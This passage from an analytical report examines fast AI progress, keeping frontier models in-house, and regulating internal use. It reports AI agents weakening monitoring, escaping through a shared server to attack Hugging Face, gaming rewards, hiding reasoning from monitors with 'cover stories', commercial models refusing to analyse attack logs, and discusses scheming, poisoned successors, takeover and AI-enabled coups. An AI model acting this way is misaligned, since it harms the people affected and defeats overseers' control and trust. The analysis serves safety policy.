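Faster progress also widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public one, even if the delay before release stays the same. The gap equals the delay multiplied by the speed-up, measured in months of progress at the old pace. For example, if progress doubles in speed, a three-month delay creates a six-month gap. The table applies this calculation to METR's central estimate and to the lower and higher figures that would not have surprised METR.

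| Delay before release | Gap at 1.3 times the old pace | Gap at twice the old pace | Gap at 3 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 3.9 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 7.8 months | 12 months | 18 months |

OpenAI held back GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If AI progress doubled in speed, the same delay would leave the public behind by what used to be a year of progress. A developer could keep the gap constant by halving its delay, but it would then have half as long to test each model. Earlier release may or may not make anyone safer.

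The table assumes that progress is smooth and that a developer always has a finished model waiting. In practice, progress comes in jumps, and the gap shrinks to almost nothing on the day a company releases its best model. Direct measurements are scarce. METR's graph includes some unreleased Anthropic models, and dprkay points out that two of them have the same dates as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress. But dprkay thinks these are versions of the same underlying models, so they don't show how far ahead Anthropic's best model was.

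The gap also makes acceleration harder for outsiders to see. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the only change was a single jump with Mythos. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator who tracks only released models would therefore see the acceleration late and might underestimate it.

### Can the checks keep up?

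In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. However good the model is, a hospital or a court needs time to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is liable. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

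This is a strong reason to expect slower effects on the wider economy. It applies less to frontier developers, which already have the model, the computing cluster and staff who want to use them. It also supports the claim that checks will fall behind, because safety reviews, audits and legislation depend on the same slow human and organisational change.

Code review shows the problem on a small scale. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code. If everyone merges eight times as much code, reading it with the same care takes eight hours a day. The engineer can read less carefully or let another model do most of the reading. Kwa suggests that if AI speeds up coding enough, researchers may no longer have time to read any of the code.

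*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measuring what models can do is also getting harder. The Hugging Face incident showed that warnings help only if people act on them.

If AI doubles the pace of research, it can also speed up some of the checks on that research. A monitor that reads agents' actions can run all night and cover far more than a person could. But a person still has to decide what to do about a serious alert, and understanding why a model misbehaved can take weeks.

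Competition gives companies a reason not to wait. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company can use its models to extend its lead. According to the incentive premise, a company takes care because it suffers from its own errors. Here, the company also loses ground to competitors with every week it spends checking, and much of the harm from an error would fall on other people. This is partly why Pachocki proposed that developers commit to stop at agreed limits until their ability to monitor AI catches up.

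### Flaws passed to the next model

An agent that works on its successor can write the training code, generate training examples, grade the successor's answers or build the tools that monitor it. A flaw in the agent could affect the new model through any of these, even if the agent doesn't intend it. If a grader rewards answers that an agent obtained improperly, as the grader did in the hospital statistics case, the next model learns that getting around a block works.

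Stix and colleagues worry more about scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. A company might unknowingly assign such a model to research, even safety research, and so give it the access and computing power it needs to make its successors share its goals. Nobody has documented a frontier model doing this in real work. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October show that one part of this scenario is possible, but they seem to have been trying to finish ordinary tasks.

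Experiments show that a model can pass on a trait in ways that people would struggle to notice. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything suspicious from the lists and trained a second model on the rest, and it came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour also spread this way, but the effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. Starting the next model from a newly pretrained base may therefore reduce this risk, but not the risks from bad grading or faulty code.

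A developer can also test each new model and keep the weights of the old ones, so if it finds a flaw, it can go back to a clean version and train again. But this works only if it finds the flaw in time. Suppose a subtle flaw takes six months to find. A developer that builds a new model every six months will have one successor to discard. A developer that builds one every three months will have two, and may also have to check all the code, data and monitoring tools the flawed models produced. It still controls every copy, as the reversibility premise requires, but it may no longer have a version it can trust.

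## Does keeping a model in-house make it safer?

A developer with a powerful new model can release it, keep it for its own staff or leave it unused. Developers that release a model normally use it internally too, so keeping it in-house only prevents customers from using it. The developer can still use it for its own work, including research on the next model.

### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

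In November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing over whether to keep new models in-house. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. Some people wanted to stop training new models altogether.

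The sources gave two technical reasons for their alarm. More capable models get better at earning training rewards by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The most advanced internal models had also sometimes hidden their reasoning from monitors or given them a "cover story".

Both problems remain when the users are employees. The sources also told Mills that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, which is a problem for a company even if it never sells them.

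OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic's reply addresses the sources' complaint more directly, because slowing a release does not make a model easier to contain beforehand. But OpenAI had by then extended its monitoring to training and testing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that within a week Anthropic also announced it would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones.

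The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of either company. The report is good evidence that staff disagreed, but it doesn't show which view was more common. People outside the companies were also concerned about internal use. In October, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, had called for safeguards on risky internal uses as well as on public releases.

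### Five risks compared

The table compares keeping a model in-house with releasing it and also using it internally.

| Risk | Effect of keeping the model in | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Falls sharply | Outsiders can't use the model unless they steal it |
| Misalignment | Falls outside the company, but not in research | The model can still shape its successor, and fewer people look for its faults |
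| Theft of the model | Copying through its answers falls, but theft of the weights falls much less | The weights are still on the company's servers |
| Concentration of power | Rises | Only the developer has the strongest system |
| Society's lack of warning | Rises | Outsiders learn only what the company discloses or fails to contain |

The strongest argument for keeping a model in-house is that it limits misuse. Suppose one person in a million wants help with a biological weapon. A service with 500 million users would have 500 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would probably have none.

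Over a longer period the benefit is less certain. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on an AI Futures Project blog, argues that delaying release probably reduces misuse for some weeks or months, has an unclear effect over the next few years, and is probably harmful after that. Defenders need good models too, and a series of small releases gives people time to adapt, whereas a release after a long delay could confront them with a large jump in capability. According to the post, permanently holding back the best models might give defenders the biggest advantage, but it would be very expensive and require unusual discipline.

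The best policy may also differ between biological attacks and cyberattacks. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hampering defenders much. Refusing cybersecurity requests can block defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs. A developer worried only about biological weapons may therefore be able to release a model that refuses dangerous biology requests.

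Keeping a model in-house does less to prevent theft. It stops rivals from copying some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation), but the weights are still worth stealing. Stix and colleagues list foreign states, terrorist groups, competitors and rogue employees among the possible thieves, and note that an AI agent could also take a model out of the company. If thieves did get the weights of an unreleased model, the rest of the world would have had no chance to prepare for what it can do.

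Rivals can also openly use a released model to speed up their own AI research. *Beware delaying public deployment* says this is plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release, because it brings more powerful AI sooner and reduces the leader's advantage. The post tentatively concludes that the benefits of release are still larger, and that safeguards against using the model for frontier AI research could reduce the harm.

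Keeping a misaligned model in-house does prevent some harm. A model that only employees can reach has fewer ways to affect the world, so it would need to be more capable to take over than one used by millions of people. But the important mistake may be made years before a dangerous model is ready for release. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* imagines a misaligned model that automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a superintelligent successor. By December, company and government leaders defer to that successor, and one of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030. A safety test before public release would come too late here, because the successor could fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to withhold it. The scenario is fiction, but it shows why the AI Futures Project would put more of the checks before a model is used for research.

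The public already gets little warning of what unreleased models can do. It learned how good one unreleased version of Claude was at mathematics when an Anthropic mathematician used it to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It learned about OpenAI's research model because the model's agents broke into Hugging Face. Since Anthropic chose to announce the proof and OpenAI was responding to an accident, a government that wants to know what AI will be able to do next year can't rely on either kind of disclosure.

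A developer could give early access to selected researchers, officials and businesses. This would provide some of the warning that full release would, with less risk of misuse. *Beware delaying public deployment* predicts that limited access would miss most of the benefits of full release, because a wide range of users is better at discovering what a model can do, and because the public would still not have seen the model.

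### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that a company afraid to release a model should be more afraid to let it do AI research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, compares keeping such a model for internal research to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. The reasoning has three premises:

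1. If a company thinks a model is too dangerous to release, it doubts that the model will refuse harmful requests and that its monitors will catch the failures.
2. Every problem that a company must solve to make a model safe for the public is one it must also solve before trusting the model to build its successor.
3. A failure in research is worse than a failure in public, because the successor can do everything the current model can do, and more.

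It follows that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. Patel thinks companies should take time before a release to make the model honest and to build safeguards against its use for weapons and cyberattacks. They might also train the public version to refuse frontier AI research. But he thinks the company should not use the model for that research until it is released.

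A company could have good reason to call a model "too dangerous to release" and still trust it in the lab. Suppose a model does exactly what its user asks, including designing a pathogen. Releasing it to the public would be dangerous because some users would want to do harm. But if 200 vetted researchers use it only to train a better model, its obedience is what they want. The danger in research comes mainly from what a model might do against its users' wishes, and this model does what they ask.

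Amodei (2026) makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though not as an objection to Patel. He writes that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can inspect the model's internals, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. If these are separate problems, the second premise is false as it stands. A filter that stops strangers from getting weapons advice is essential for a public chatbot but may not be needed on a training cluster.

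Patel argues that both uses depend on monitoring. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he says, they can't be trusted to catch a group of rogue agents poisoning the next model's training data or leaving backdoors in its sandbox.

It is partly true that keeping a model in-house makes it safer. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful attempts. If the model were public and 500 people each made one attempt, about five would succeed, and the company might reasonably decide not to release it. Inside the company, if the model is obedient and the researchers are honest, there may be no harmful attempts for the monitor to miss, in which case the same monitor would be good enough.

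The calculation changes if the model is misaligned, because the agents themselves then make the harmful attempts. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents tried something harmful each day, they would make 30 attempts a day and 900 in a 30-day month, and the monitor would miss nine of those 900. The number could be higher, since agents can share what they learn, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

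Monitors also have different jobs in public and internal use. On a public service, a monitor may fail because a student and a terrorist ask the same question about a virus and it can't tell them apart. This doesn't show that it would miss an agent switching off an alarm. But if it fails because the model hides what it is doing, it will probably fail in both settings. Mills's sources described the second problem, so Patel's argument applies well to the models they were discussing, though not to every model a company might withhold. Before a company uses an unreleased model for research, it should have to explain whether it is withholding the model because the public might misuse it or because the model itself might not be trustworthy.

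The third premise also has exceptions. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, whereas a company can delete a flawed successor if it finds the flaw in time. Patel could reply that the company might not find the flaw, and that a successor able to escape could do this kind of damage and more. This makes a research failure worse in the extreme case, but not in every case.

Public use is also a limited test of whether a model is safe to use for research. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds the essay very convincing overall and restates it as advice to take the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one, but doubts that a trouble-free period in public would be strong evidence that the model is safe to build its successor. This doubt seems justified, because customers ask for essays and software, and almost none can give a model the chance to tamper with a frontier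 training run. A good public record should therefore count only a little in favour of using a model for research, though a bad one should count heavily against it.

### Exclusive use and concentrated power

Even a perfectly aligned model could be dangerous if only a few people can use it. This worry is almost the opposite of the premise that internal use is safe because its users are a small, known group.

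A group that wants to seize power illegally normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or report the plot. Suppose each recruit has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about 90% with ten recruits, but less than 1% with 500. If AI systems could do the work of the other 490, the plotters would no longer need most of the people who might have stopped them.

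Stix and colleagues, mostly from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next system. The group might plan to abuse it from the start, or begin with harmless aims and drift into abuse. They could use it to write persuasive material, find and exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and organise complicated schemes. Unlike most corporate abusers, they might not need subordinates or leave a paper trail.

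Secrecy makes the danger worse, because governments and rivals can't respond to an advantage they don't know about. When a company expands by buying chips and building data centres, outsiders can often tell. Stix and colleagues argue that rapid progress through better software might give no such signal.

Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting it. A government might come to depend on a company's AI for intelligence or military planning, and so gradually give the company influence over its decisions. Regulators might be too slow to follow what the company was doing. If AI did most of the work of the company's employees, they would have less power to object by going on strike.

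In 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, identified three routes to an AI-enabled coup. Leaders could replace officials or soldiers with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI that others use. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks. Keeping a model in-house matters most directly for exclusive access, but it could also make secret loyalties easier to build. Stix and colleagues describe how a rogue employee could tamper with training data so that a hidden loyalty persists from one model to the next. Outside researchers can't look for such a loyalty in a model they have never used.

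These scenarios are hypothetical. Nobody has used a frontier model to carry out a coup, and a company with excellent software still doesn't command an army. The Forethought researchers respond that armies may come to rely on AI too, in which case whoever controls the AI may not need the soldiers' consent. The danger therefore depends on decisions that governments have yet to make, as well as on how capable the models become.

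Competition is another safeguard, because no developer has exclusive use of the strongest model if several have equally good ones. But a lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when progress is fast, and if all the rivals kept their best models in-house, only a handful of companies would still have the most powerful AI.

Patel expects companies to move toward keeping models in-house unless something stops them. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions, and on skills such as designing slides, which contribute nothing to AI research. New releases may also provoke a public backlash if they replace workers. The benefits of release also shrink compared with those of reaching superintelligence first. AdamYedidia quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a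 third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. If this estimate is right, customers already get less than 30% of the company's compute.

Releasing a model would only partly solve the problem, because others could use it but the developer would still control it. The developer would hold the weights, and could cut customers off or run a version without safeguards on more computers than anyone else could afford. An executive planning a coup would lose the advantage of surprise but keep many other advantages. Release also gives new abilities to criminals and hostile governments, so some people may prefer to leave those abilities with one accountable company. How good that option is depends on whether anyone can hold the company to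 account.

People plotting a coup with AI would also have to trust the AI. The fewer people they involve, the less able they are to check what it is doing, and a misaligned model could help them take power and then keep it for itself. This might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones would create the risk of an AI takeover as well as a coup.

A company could instead tell the government about its best models without releasing them. This would remove much of the secrecy without giving criminals access to the models. But if only a few senior officials know, they may be unable to act, as happens in *AI 2027*, or they may want the models for themselves. The Forethought researchers include heads of state among those who might attempt an AI-enabled coup. Informing a legislature and independent experts as well would make it harder for the company or the officials to misuse the models.

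## Regulating a product and regulating a dangerous activity

Whether anyone can hold a developer to account depends partly on when its legal duties begin. A product rule applies once a company sells something or other people start to use it, while an activity rule applies once the dangerous work begins, even if the company never sells anything. For example, a toymaker has to meet safety standards for the toys it puts on sale, but it can build an unsafe prototype and throw it away. A laboratory needs permission before it modifies a dangerous virus, even if it has no customers.

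Kwon and Casper argue that frontier AI regulation inherited three assumptions from product rules: development and deployment happen at different times, risk comes from use outside the company, and duties start when a product reaches the market. These assumptions work for toys but work badly for a model that does its developer's research for months before release, because the model is already in use and can cause harm during that time.

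### A product rule that covers some internal use

Product rules can extend to internal use. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and counts software as a product. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves it did neither. But "putting into service" includes a product's first use in the course of business, and a company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Suppose a firm in Munich writes software to steer its own forklifts and never sells it. If a forklift hits a visitor because the software is defective, the visitor can probably claim compensation.

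The directive is less likely to cover a frontier developer's internal work. The first use must take place in the EU, so a model that American staff run on American servers may never count as put into service. The directive also helps only after someone has been hurt. The claimant must generally prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, although a court can order the company to disclose evidence and will normally presume a defect if the company refuses. If a flaw passes from one internal model to the next, there may be nobody to bring a claim for years.

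### Nuclear plants

US nuclear law applies much earlier. The U.S. Code's *License required* generally makes it illegal to manufacture, possess or use a nuclear reactor without a licence, whether or not the owner sells electricity.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its resident inspector programme in 1978, and each plant now has at least two inspectors. They read the operators' logbooks, watch repairs and tests, ask employees about safety concerns and check that the plant has fixed earlier problems. Some of the roughly 150 inspectors work at construction sites, before the reactor has run. The regulation reproduced by FindLaw gives them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the company to provide a rent-free office. Inspectors might become too friendly with plant staff over time,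 so the NRC discourages socialising with them and limits each posting to seven years.

In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that cut baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38%, while keeping two inspectors at each plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts by citing 25 years of safe operation under the current system and inspections that produced few findings. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers questioned whether the agency had properly evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms. Even if the cuts are sensible, they came after decades of close inspection. Frontier developers have no comparable record, so the NRC's decision is a poor argument for inspecting them lightly from the start.

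### Genetically modified microbes

Stix and colleagues compared internal AI deployment with seven other safety-critical fields, including reactor research and experimental aircraft. They focused most on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they considered most like AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. For example, a thief can make unlimited copies of a model's stolen weights, much as a microbe that escapes from a laboratory can reproduce.

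The EU has regulated work with genetically modified micro-organisms inside laboratories and factories since 1990, according to biosafety.be's *EU Regulatory Framework*. The current law, *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), covers "any activity" in which someone modifies, grows, stores, transports or destroys these organisms under containment. It has no general exemption for research. A laboratory must notify the national authority before it first uses a site for such work. It must also assess the risk of each use and assign the use to one of four classes.

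| Class | Risk | What must happen before the work starts at a notified site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Nothing more, but the laboratory keeps its risk assessment on file |
| 2 | Low | The laboratory notifies the authority, then starts at once if it has already notified work of this class or higher there; otherwise it waits up to 45 days for any objection |
| 3 | Moderate | The authority consents in writing, within 45 days if the site already meets the requirements for this class, or 90 days if not |
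| 4 | High | As for class 3 |

A laboratory that is unsure which class applies must use the stricter protections unless it convinces the authority that weaker ones are enough. It must report accidents immediately. National authorities inspect laboratories and can suspend work if they learn that it is riskier than they thought.

The directive does not apply to organisms already approved for sale under rules that require a similar environmental risk assessment, as long as the laboratory follows the conditions of that approval. This is almost the reverse of the view that internal use is low-risk. An organism that never leaves the laboratory needs its own controls because nobody has assessed it for release.

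The European Commission's *The experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2026) covers 2022 to 2024, when research and development still made up most of the notified work. No country reported an accident, but inspectors found laboratories that had started work without notifying anyone, or had used facilities not approved for the containment level they needed. Several countries had trouble processing notifications on time, partly because their authorities were short of staff.

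The absence of accidents is encouraging, but less so than it sounds, because a release counts as an accident only if it is significant and could endanger people or the environment. National authorities mostly leave that judgement to biosafety officers, who usually work for the laboratory. Several countries reported minor leaks, power cuts and equipment failures that did not meet this definition.

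### Banks' internal models

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will stop repaying their loans. Customers rarely see these models, but a bad one can lead a bank to lend far too much. US supervisors issued guidance on them in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

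Here the bank's own use of a model triggers scrutiny. The bank should generally validate a model before first using it, by examining its design and data and comparing its output with real outcomes. If the bank needs the model urgently, it can start using it before validation, but should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. How much scrutiny the model gets depends on what it is for and how much business relies on it.

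The first people to inspect the model usually work for the bank. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. Government supervisors then oversee the bank as a whole.

This guidance is much weaker than the nuclear and biological rules. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can act if poor management of the bank's models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about them. For now, the guidance may cover a bank's old loan model but not an agent that rewrites the model's code, and the bank decides for itself what controls the agent needs.

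### Who pays when internal work goes wrong?

According to the incentive premise, an organisation is careful with its internal systems because it bears the losses from its own errors. Nuclear law doesn't rely on this incentive. An operator could lose a reactor worth billions of dollars in a meltdown, but the government still puts inspectors in the plant because neighbours could lose their homes or their health.

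Suppose an AI developer wants to test some agents. It can start now, or first spend two weeks isolating the computers, a delay that would cost it $10 million. Without isolation, there is a 1% chance that the agents get out and do $2 billion of damage. The developer would bear $200 million of that and outsiders the other $1.8 billion.

| | Developer alone | Everyone, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
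| Gain from skipping isolation | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss | 1% of $200 million = $2 million | 1% of $2 billion = $20 million |
| Result | Gains $8 million | Lose $10 million |

A developer that cared only about its own costs would skip the isolation, even if it had estimated the risk perfectly. It would pay for isolation only if it had to bear at least half of the damage.

The example leaves out any benefit to outsiders from faster research. If starting two weeks earlier were worth $15 million to them, the total gain would be $25 million against an expected loss of $20 million, and skipping isolation would be better overall. A rule that always required isolation would then do more harm than good. But the developer's own calculation would be the same with or without that benefit, so the public couldn't tell from its decision to go ahead which case applied.

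Making the developer liable for all the damage would fix the incentive in this example. It would not work for the largest risks, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $50 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society, but the company would lose money by buying it.

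Existing liability law also leaves gaps for smaller losses. Under the EU's new directive, only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

The premise fits some of what happens at frontier developers. When an upgrade crashed Anthropic's training jobs, the company lost its own computing time and quickly found the cause. The Hugging Face incident also delayed OpenAI's own work, since the company paused training and slowed down to add safeguards. But most of that delay came after OpenAI discovered the attack. When staff let testing continue after the alert in June, stopping would certainly have delayed their work, while much of the possible harm would have fallen on others. They may simply have misjudged the danger, but the incentives would not have corrected the mistake.

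Even an organisation that bears the whole loss can be careless. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades. Early that year it had adopted an internal model that roughly halved its estimate of the risk, and the spreadsheets behind the model contained a formula error. The bank had a strong financial reason to find the error, and the supervisors' first guidance on checking models was already in force.

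### Is AI work enough like these activities?

Regulators can measure radiation, and microbiologists have long-established lists of organisms that cause disease, but AI has no agreed measure of hazard. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up varied widely with the method of analysis, and danger is harder to measure than speed. The bank regulators, who have much more experience with models than most governments, left generative AI out of their guidance for a similar reason.

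The EU regulated modified microbes while acknowledging in the directive's preamble that the nature and scale of the risks "are not yet fully known", and it therefore called for case-by-case assessment. But laboratories can base those assessments on existing classifications of natural microbes. AI has no similar classifications, so a rule that requires stricter protections in case of doubt could put almost every new model in the highest class. Even in biology, seven countries told the Commission they had difficulty interpreting the directive, particularly because of newer genetic techniques.

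A rule for AI could instead classify uses partly as banks do, by what the model is for and what depends on it. An inspector can check whether an agent can launch training runs or reach the internet even if there is no agreed measure of how dangerous the agent is. The test would be crude because two models with the same permissions may behave very differently, but it would identify the uses that deserve a closer look.

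Most AI work at a frontier developer is ordinary software work. A rule covering "any activity" would include an engineer who asks an agent to tidy a script. The microbe directive deals with this by requiring little of work in class 1, its lowest-risk category, but ordinary AI tasks may be harder to classify safely. The agent that switched off OpenAI's security alerts in October was repairing a testing system, a task most people would have put in class 1.

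It may be unclear what regulators should classify. A reactor stays in one place, but Kwon and Casper describe internal AI systems as parts of a changing network, in which one system can call others or modify the code they depend on. Case-by-case consent could also be too slow. A developer that built a new model every three months would spend half of each cycle waiting for a 45-day decision, and all of it waiting for a 90-day one. Regulators would probably have to approve a type of work under set conditions, then inspect the work as it continued.

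Companies might also object that inspectors would learn trade secrets. An inspector who knew how a developer trained its best model could leak the method or take a job with a rival. The microbe directive lets a laboratory ask to keep some information confidential, but not the organism's general characteristics, the location, the risk class, the containment measures or the expected harmful effects. Belgium has also changed what it publishes about permits, to keep information from people who might misuse it.

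In AI, the evidence about risk may itself be a trade secret. Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence for that reason, but METR's staff had already seen it and used it to reach their conclusions. Secrecy is therefore a better reason not to publish everything than to keep inspectors out, although inspectors would still need vetting and limits on where they could work next.

Inspection could also slow safety research. A test of a model without its safeguards looks especially dangerous, so a system of risk classes might delay it longest. If the developer kept using the model for other work in the meantime, the delay could make everyone less safe. Exempting safety tests would be a mistake, since the attack on Hugging Face began with one. It would be better to adapt the banks' rule for urgent cases and let a developer start a test before the review was complete if it accepted tighter limits,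 such as complete isolation from the internet. Someone would have to check the isolation first, because OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but got out through a shared server.

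## How frontier AI laws treat models that are never released

Most duties in frontier AI laws begin when a developer releases a model, but several lawmakers have added duties for models that a developer uses only internally.

Suppose a California company with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Kestrel using 3 × 10^26 computing operations and never offers it to customers. For six months, the company's staff run Kestrel as a large group of agents that write training code and carry out experiments for its next commercial model. The staff and servers are in the United States.

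### The EU AI Act and use inside Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It covers an AI system once the developer places the system on the market or puts it into service. Under the Act's definitions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a developer can put a system into service "for own use". For general-purpose models, the article on scope mentions only placing on the market.

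Pistillo, of Apollo Research, describes four ways in which the Act could apply to an internal system. The developer could put the system into service for its own use in the EU. It could place the system on the market, if that includes supplying it to its own business. Its staff in the EU could use the system, which would make the developer a "deployer" located there. Or people in the EU could use the system's output, even if the system runs elsewhere. Pistillo has doubts about the second route, because it stretches the ordinary meaning of placing a system "on the market" and makes "putting into service" largely redundant.

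As described, Kestrel probably falls outside all four, because nobody in the EU uses it or its results. But a small change could bring it within scope. If the company gives its Dublin engineers access, it is arguably putting Kestrel into service in the EU. If it only sends them Kestrel's research results, they are using its output there.

Kestrel wrote some of the training code for the company's next model. If the company sells that model in Europe, someone could argue that Europeans are using Kestrel's output. But Pistillo's example covers only EU staff who use research results, and a court might find the code too remote from the finished product.

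### When a model counts as on the market

Covering Kestrel as a system would achieve little, because the Act's heaviest duties on systems apply to uses such as hiring, credit and policing, not to AI research. The duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" would matter more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Kestrel's took 30 times that. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

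These duties depend on whether the company has placed Kestrel on the market, and the main guidance on that is in recital 97 of the Act's preamble. The text on Mishcon de Reya's site makes three relevant points:

- If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes", if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
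- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, but it does not explain how direct the connection must be. The company would rely on the exception for internal processes. It could argue that its customers use other models and would notice nothing if Kestrel disappeared. A regulator could answer that the company runs Kestrel because it is essential to the next product.

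The statement about systemic risk seems to make this argument unnecessary, since under it the exception doesn't apply to models like Kestrel. The company's best reply is that "relevant obligations" means those that apply once a model is within the Act's scope. On that reading, the statement doesn't extend the scope to a model that nobody has used in the EU.

The company can also cite the Act's articles, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. If the company never places Kestrel on the market, it can argue that the exclusion never ends. Pistillo responds that the exclusion ends when the company builds Kestrel into a working system with access to code and computers. Otherwise, the Act would cover a company's weaker internal tools and exempt the most capable ones.

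That would be an odd result, and Pistillo's reading fits the Act's purpose better. But that reading relies on a recital to interpret "the market" in an article. As Pistillo notes, EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles. A court could decide that the recital only clarifies the article, or that it adds something the article leaves out.

Other commentators mostly agree with Pistillo about scope. Kwon and Casper think most general-purpose models in operational use inside a developer would be covered, because the developer will have built them into systems. In the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) considers whether the Act covers the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and warns companies not to assume "that what stays in-house stays out of scope". The Commission has been able to fine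 developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The research exemptions

Two further provisions exempt research, and Kestrel does nothing else.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company has "specifically developed" for scientific research and uses for that "sole purpose". Pistillo argues that the exemption is narrow, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately and does not exempt it once a system is in service. To tell the two kinds of research apart, Pistillo borrows from the EU's law on chemicals. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include a trial run in a factory. In AI, scientific research might mean deliberately training a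 small model to be deceptive, to study whether safety training removes the deception. Kestrel would not qualify for the exemption, because it is helping to build something the company will sell.

The comparison with chemicals works better for purpose than for size, because some pure science is enormous, as Pistillo acknowledges with the example of the Large Hadron Collider. But purpose can also be unclear at the time. If Kestrel discovers a new way for neural networks to learn, the company might publish the discovery as science and use it in a product a year later. A developer could exploit this by calling a model scientific until its results prove useful. The words "specifically" and "sole" make that claim difficult for Kestrel, which the company built to speed up commercial work.

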